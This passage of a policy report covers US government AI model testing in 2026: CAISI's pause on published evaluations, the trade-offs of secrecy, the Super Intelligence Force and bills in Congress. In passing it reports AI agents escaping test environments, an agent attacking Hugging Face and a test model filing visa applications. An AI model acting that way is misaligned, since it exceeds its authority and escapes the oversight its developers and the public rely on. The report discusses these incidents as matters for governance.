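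The centers would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. All four work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center. They could still catch technical errors, particularly if they reran the tests and reported disagreements to the National Cyber Director as well as to the NSA. They would be less suited to challenging the NSA over where to set the threshold.

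The Energy Department's laboratories might be better placed to review a classified test, because their staff could do so without reporting to the official who wrote it. All ten laboratories in the taskforce are federally funded research centers, like the four the federation proposed, but the Energy Department sponsors them. Some have less experience with cyberattacks than those four, but Idaho, Sandia and Pacific Northwest have worked on infrastructure security for years.

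The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on what an organization does, such as running part of the power grid, so a small utility could tell whether it qualifies. Publishing them would reveal nothing about the benchmark, and it would let NIST make a decision in a process where it can now only advise.

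## The June 2026 halt on published evaluations

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that his officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. CAISI was publishing evaluations again by mid-July, but only of Chinese models. As of early December, nobody appears to have announced an end to the pause.

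### What the officials told CAISI

The Journal cited unnamed sources, and the government does not appear to have published the instruction. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while agencies carried out the executive order. It came as concern grew that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would apparently keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, so the taskforce had no reason to stop.

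It is hard to say when such a pause should end. The framework for companies was due by 1 August, which suggests a pause of about two months. But Trump also told the agencies to "maintain" the classified benchmark, and that work has no end date.

The scope of the halt is also unclear. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, describes the instruction as covering reports on the capabilities of leading models. If so, CAISI could still publish test methods and, arguably, results for Chinese models that trail the American ones.

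Rivalry within the government may also have motivated the pause. The Journal called the executive order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Stopping CAISI from publishing would make it a weaker rival to that group. Cairncross doesn't run the Commerce Department, so Secretary Lutnick presumably agreed to the pause or at least didn't fight it. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

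In May, the Commerce Department had already removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Completed and published evaluations

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the order but had published about five. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) mistakenly reports the larger figure as the number published.

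The public record before the halt was smaller than the mistake makes it seem. In the year before the halt, CAISI published three evaluations, all of Chinese models. The last published US government test that focused mainly on an American model was of OpenAI's o1, in December 2024. When Cairncross stepped in, the government had published almost nothing about American models for 18 months, so the halt may have made CAISI's existing practice official.

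Some results for American models still appeared as comparisons. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and gave its scores. In July, the written results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 compared it with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. The halt could explain the change, but so could a request from a company or from the British institute, which helped run the tests.

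### What has appeared since

CAISI's first evaluation after the halt was its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that includes appendices on CAISI's methods. CAISI finished it on 8 July and NIST released it on 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's story and before the framework was due. The Kimi K3 results followed on 23 July. On 17 September CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, according to Anthropic's analysis of that model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Between 17 July and 17 September, CAISI published as many evaluations as it had in the year before the halt.

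In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That fairly describes the center's evaluations of American models, but it is wrong if taken literally.

CAISI's latest evaluations reportedly also leave out content manipulation, such as the Chinese Communist Party narratives it had measured in DeepSeek's models. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports of this omission in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August. Fear of cyberattacks and bioweapons can't explain it, because knowing that a model repeats propaganda doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

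The center has also kept publishing guidance. NIST lists a document on preparing for and responding to incidents during model training and testing, and the November draft on uplift studies. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October, shows that some work with the government still becomes public. FedScoop called it the first benchmark from Scale's then 20-month-old partnership with the center. But Scale published it, so it is weak evidence that the center itself may publish more freely.

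The halt therefore either never covered Chinese models and test methods or no longer does. It may still cover American models. The White House finalized its framework by early August, so a pause meant to last until then should be over, but CAISI has published no evaluation of an American model in the four months since. It may still be under orders not to publish one, or it may never have planned to.

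### The case for secrecy

Attackers can use a published evaluation to choose a model. In September CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This finding would help a criminal looking for a free hacking tool. Skilled criminals could have identified the model themselves, since NIST used a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University to test Kimi K3's ability to exploit software flaws. Less skilled ones would find an official ranking more useful, particularly in biology, where a novice can't easily tell good advice from bad.

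For closed models, the worry is that a reliable public ranking could help a foreign intelligence service decide which company to steal from. Companies already reveal much about their models' abilities when they advertise them, so publishing one more score for hacking ability may add little. Publication would reveal more if CAISI found an ability that the developer had not noticed or mentioned, such as unusually good advice on growing viruses.

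Developers can also train on published questions, deliberately or not, which can inflate their models' scores. Suppose a model can solve half of a 100-question test, but 20 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. It will get those 20 right and about 40 of the other 80, scoring about 60 percent instead of 50. That is a good reason to hide the questions, but the testers could still publish the score.

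Published scores could reveal something about the NSA's classified threshold, though. If CAISI reported that one model solved 70 percent of its hacking tasks and another solved 50 percent, and people learned that the NSA had designated only the first, outsiders could guess roughly where the threshold lay. This is probably the best argument for a pause in June 2026, when the agencies were still designing the benchmark.

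Companies may also share more with testers who keep results confidential. They give testers versions of their models with safeguards removed, and they would be less willing to do so if testers might publicly describe every successful attack before the companies had fixed the problem. They could also lose customers over a bad result. Still, UK AISI has published test results for American models, including GPT-5.5, and companies have kept working with it. Testers can evidently publish some results without losing access, though companies might withhold more from a tester that published everything.

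The misuse argument doesn't explain CAISI's choices well. Dangerous abilities are hardest to contain in open-weight models, yet CAISI has kept publishing the results of hacking tests on Chinese models whose weights are open or soon will be. A better explanation is that the administration wants customers to avoid Chinese models and has no cooperation from their developers to lose.

### The case for publishing

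Outsiders can check a published result. NIST disclosed that it had estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which makes the estimate less certain than those for other models. It also reported that the model succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network, so readers can calculate that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent. An official who saw only the headline finding, that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models, would not know how rough the measurement was.

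Buyers also need the details. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI compared it with, but GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack with malicious instructions than other Chinese open-weight models. A business choosing a Chinese model to run an agent would care more about hijacking, while a health ministry might care more about the biology questions. Allied governments without their own testing institute have few other independent sources for either result.

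Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made a similar case in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He wrote that open findings benefit the whole research community and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He praised the NSA's expertise and acknowledged the risk that adversaries could steal American technology or tamper with it. He asked that CAISI and the NSA work together and that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible".

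Publication also lets people judge whether testing changes anything. Tucker (2026) pointed out in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the government's new process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. The public should want to know if CAISSI finds a serious weakness in a model and the company releases it anyway. If the company fixes the weakness, that is an argument for giving CAISSI more money. It currently gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News.

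The center's weak position makes this more pressing. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center has no permanent leader, and the head of NIST is filling in. Critics fear that officials could change or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Supporters of the arrangement think that being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right, but without published findings, outsiders would struggle to notice if officials were interfering with the center's work.

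The AP compares AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose results are public. The comparison works for tests of reliability and resistance to hijacking, but less well for tests of weapons knowledge. Publishing a car's poor crash results doesn't help anyone cause a crash, but a report that a model gives accurate advice on nerve agents could help someone who wants to poison people.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom-of-information law for records about the August framework. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

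### Middle courses

The simplest compromise is to publish results and keep the questions secret. Kelley reported a step in this direction on 27 July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). The platform, called the AI Technology Evaluation, is to provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. If the data stay exclusive, developers can't train on them. NIST has tested face-recognition software in a similar way for more than two decades. Companies submit their programs, and NIST runs them on images the companies have never seen and publishes the scores with the companies' names. Even hidden questions become less reliable if a developer can submit many versions and keep the one that scores best, so NIST would need to limit submissions or replace the questions regularly. The platform is also meant to measure performance, which is different from looking for weapons risks.

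Publishing methods without results is safer still. NIST did this with its draft on uplift studies. Researchers can use such guidance to run better tests of their own, but it doesn't include the government's findings.

Delaying publication would protect companies while they fix their safeguards, and the GLM-5.2 report suggests how long the delay should be. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind American models overall and four months behind in hacking. Once anyone can download an equivalent model, there is little point in hiding what an older American one can do. A six-month delay would therefore protect most of the cybersecurity information worth protecting. The results would come too late for most buyers, but researchers and Congress could still use them. Nuclear and biological findings might need a longer delay, because models with similar overall ability don't necessarily have similar knowledge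 of weapons.

The government could also combine many models in one report. UK AISI did this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. Readers learn how fast the risk is growing without necessarily learning which model to misuse. The government could instead leave disclosure to the developers. OpenAI, for example, described the flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, but companies have little reason to volunteer flaws they haven't fixed.

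The remaining option for findings too sensitive for any of this is a classified report to Congress. Budd's letter cites the Journal's article as its source for the halt, which suggests the administration hadn't told him directly. A regular report could list the models tested, the agencies that took part, the serious weaknesses they found and what each company did about them. The members who read it couldn't repeat the details in public, and few have staff who could spot a badly run test. They could at least ask why a company had released a model with a known weakness and whether the other taskforce agencies had seen the result.

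## The Super Intelligence Force and the proposals in Congress

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a second interagency group on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, in a post on his social network. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

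Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Trump named three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

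The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. The members also asked the President's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control of the models. The charter does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the Force has to publish its conclusions or will continue after February.

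Most of the Super Intelligence Force's known work is about incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is building a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

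### What the Force can make companies do

In October the four leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They don't appear to have named a penalty, and Stan cites a White House account that participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. A presidential working group can't give itself the power to fine a company or block a release.

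Its members have powers of their own, so a company that ignores the Force could still end up in court. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, which might include a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. The Justice Department has set up a group to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI, and that group is also the department's main link to the Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

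Nobody has said publicly whether the Force can tell the NSA or the Commerce Department to test a particular model. It may not need that authority, since its leaders can ask Trump to order the test.

### How it differs from the taskforce

Neither CAISSI, as the institute is now called, nor the TRAINS Taskforce has an announced place in the Force. The White House has asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally, which might give them some influence. The Pentagon belongs to both the taskforce and the Force, so Michael could pass on the taskforce's findings if his department shares them with him.

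The Force's chair, Clayton, is much more powerful than the taskforce's chair, CAISSI. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and can raise a problem with the President, while CAISSI is an office without a permanent leader. If both groups wanted the same NSA experts in the same week, Clayton would probably get them.

The taskforce, however, exists to test models, and the Force has announced no tests. Developers tell the Force about problems they have noticed and are willing to report, while CAISSI's agreements let testers look for problems themselves, though they can miss some too. Self-reporting had a poor record in 2026. After OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, AI companies disclosed a series of other breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed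 AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

Incident reports have one advantage over tests because they describe what models did in real use. The taskforce could use them to write better threat scenarios if the Force shared them.

Neither group has a firm legal basis. Trump created the Force with a social media post, and the AI Safety Institute created the taskforce with a press release. Congress has not authorized either, so a later president could end both without its approval.

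### CISA is missing

The Force is supposed to work with the infrastructure operators that CISA helps defend. But the White House has left CISA out of public discussions of the group, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts told Geller that this could hurt the Force's work with operators.

The omission is odd because Trump had put CISA in joint charge of the classified cyber benchmark four months earlier. One likely reason is that the agency is weak. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote after the June order that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. Even before the order, CISA had taken a "backseat role" in the response to Mythos and similar models, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top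 cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source told Axios that the cuts had left companies less sure whom to share threat information with.

The administration does not appear to have explained CISA's absence. The closest thing to a reply came in June, four months before the Force existed, when acting director Nick Andersen insisted that CISA was ready for a leading role in carrying out the executive order, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

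On 12 November the Force's members discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report attacks and security flaws without fear of legal consequences. This is close to CISA's everyday work. The discussion was also urgent because a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. If it lapses, a water company's lawyers may advise it not to share information with any agency. Trump's top cybersecurity officials were also changing jobs that month, which *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described as a leadership vacuum.

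### The proposals in Congress

Trump's June order rules out using its testing scheme as a licensing system, so a general requirement to submit models for testing would probably have to come from Congress. The table compares the main proposals as of early December 2026.

| Proposal | Agency in charge | Is government testing compulsory? | Penalties | Effect on interagency testing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
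| Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Yes | At least $1 million a day | Energy would take over the lead from CAISSI | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | CAISI (now CAISSI) | No, but large developers would need outside audits | Civil penalties | The taskforce's chair would gain a basis in law | Draft; one part introduced as the FRONTIER Act; not law |
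| Cantwell and Rounds's letter | The White House would decide | The senators want more testing but can't require it by letter | None | Agencies would coordinate more closely | Sent in October 2026; no known public reply |

Congress could also use the defense authorization bill, which it passes almost every year. As far as I can tell, the current bill, which was still unfinished in early December, does not mention the taskforce or require companies to submit models for testing. Last year's act required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models, but only those the military uses.

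### Mandatory testing by the Energy Department

A proposal by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing AI models. The program would offer classified tests and use red teams that try at least as hard as real attackers to get around safeguards. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model.

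As introduced, the bill sets no passing score. A company complies by taking part and supplying what the department asks for, so it could legally release a model that had done alarmingly well on a weapons test. The department would report its findings and, within 360 days, propose a permanent system to Congress. Congress could then decide whether to add a power to block releases. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

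The minimum fine is $365 million a year. That is 73 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.7 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. The largest developers could afford the fine for a few weeks if an early launch were valuable enough, though they would be openly breaking the law.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about

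6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a fourteenth of the threshold. Later training would add to this total, but a capable and efficiently trained model could still be exempt. A threshold based on test results, like the NSA's, avoids this problem but requires someone to test the model first.

The Energy Department's laboratories have experts in most of the taskforce's domains, but the department would start with limited capacity, since as late as December 2025 the NNSA could not test models quickly even for nuclear risks. The department would still need the NSA's knowledge of attackers. The taskforce could continue under the bill, but CAISI would lose much of its influence because companies would be legally obliged to deal with the Energy Department instead.

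### Audits under the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his executive order. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

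Cybersecurity Dive reported that the 269-page draft would establish CAISI in law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor licensed by CAISI. All frontier developers would have to publish reports on their models and tell CAISI's director about "critical safety incidents", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would therefore require companies to give CAISI the kind of information that the Force now wants them to volunteer.

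The auditors would check whether a company meets the transparency requirements. This differs from government testing, in which cleared experts might ask the company's model about warheads. A company could follow its own risk plan and still have a dangerous model if the plan was weak. The draft includes a federal testing program, but it is voluntary, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

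Writing CAISI into law would benefit the taskforce mainly by making it more stable, because a commerce secretary could no longer abolish CAISI, its chair, by announcement. But the law would not by itself oblige the NSA or the Energy Department to lend experts, share results or attend meetings.

By late July, Obernolte and Trahan had turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It keeps the audits and transparency reports for large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

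For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains supporters' argument that a single national standard is easier for companies to follow than differing state laws. Critics fear that weaker federal rules would replace strong state ones. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking Senate leaders to let states go further than Congress.

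### The letter from Cantwell and Rounds

Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Cantwell was that committee's senior Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, chaired the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee.

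The senators want federal agencies to test models more rigorously, set safety standards and make more use of AI for defense, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). They want the tests to cover whether a model can escape the closed environment in which testers run it. NIST's public list of the taskforce's domains doesn't include this ability, but it would be an obvious addition after the summer's breakouts.

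Cantwell had published her own framework a week earlier. It has six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and includes a role for federal testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which puts her in line to chair the committee that handles much AI legislation.

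### The case for a mandate

A president can quickly cancel voluntary testing or the duties behind it. Trump ended most of Biden's testing assignments with one signature in June. A law would be harder to undo, and the argument for one has support on the right as well as the left. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, recommends that Congress authorize CAISI, increase its funding and give it "interagency levers", partly to protect its work from political turnover.

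A mandate would also cover companies that don't want to take part. The five developers with known CAISI agreements are among the most cooperative, and a new competitor could save time and avoid embarrassment by staying out. ARI and its allies write in their letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want audits to be mandatory and independent.

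But none of the proposals would cover every case. The letter calls for examining models before companies deploy them, either internally or externally, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company. Under the bill, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months without breaking the ban on untested releases. An American law would also have little effect on a Chinese company that publishes its weights from abroad.

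### The case against

The most serious objection is that testing would delay the release of models. If the government can test two models at a time and each test takes 30 days, it can test about 24 models a year. If developers submit 36 in a year, 12 will still be waiting at the end of it, and the last company in line will wait about six months. During that time, attackers could use foreign models of similar ability while American defenders waited for theirs.

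Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline after which a company may release its model even if testing is unfinished. The testers would then have to skip slow work such as laboratory uplift studies, but they already skip it under the voluntary scheme.

Cost is a weaker objection. Raising CAISSI's budget to match its British counterpart's would take roughly $70 million more a year. That is little for the federal government, and Congress could charge the developers for it. Finding enough people with both a security clearance and experience in testing models would be harder than funding the increase.

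The loss of trust is harder to judge. Companies now cooperate with CAISI by choice. If the same testers could trigger a fine of $1 million a day, companies might send lawyers to the meetings and hand over only what the law requires. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Energy Department demand a model's weights, but testers also need engineers willing to explain why the model behaves strangely. The White House also has doubts about strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

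This argument was more convincing before June 2026. Anthropic took part in government testing voluntarily, and the Commerce Department still made it withdraw its best model overnight. A law with published rules, a deadline and a right of appeal might frighten companies less than the forced withdrawal did.

I think the best option is narrower than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill but firmer than the House draft. Congress could require the leading developers to give CAISI a version of each model without safeguards for a fixed period before release, and before extensive internal use. It could also require the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies with relevant experts to take part in the testing and share their results with one another, as far as classification allows. Congress could leave the power to block a release to a later law, after seeing a few years of results.

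None of this will happen in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Democrats are planning many AI bills for the new session, according to a headline in The Express Tribune, but Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
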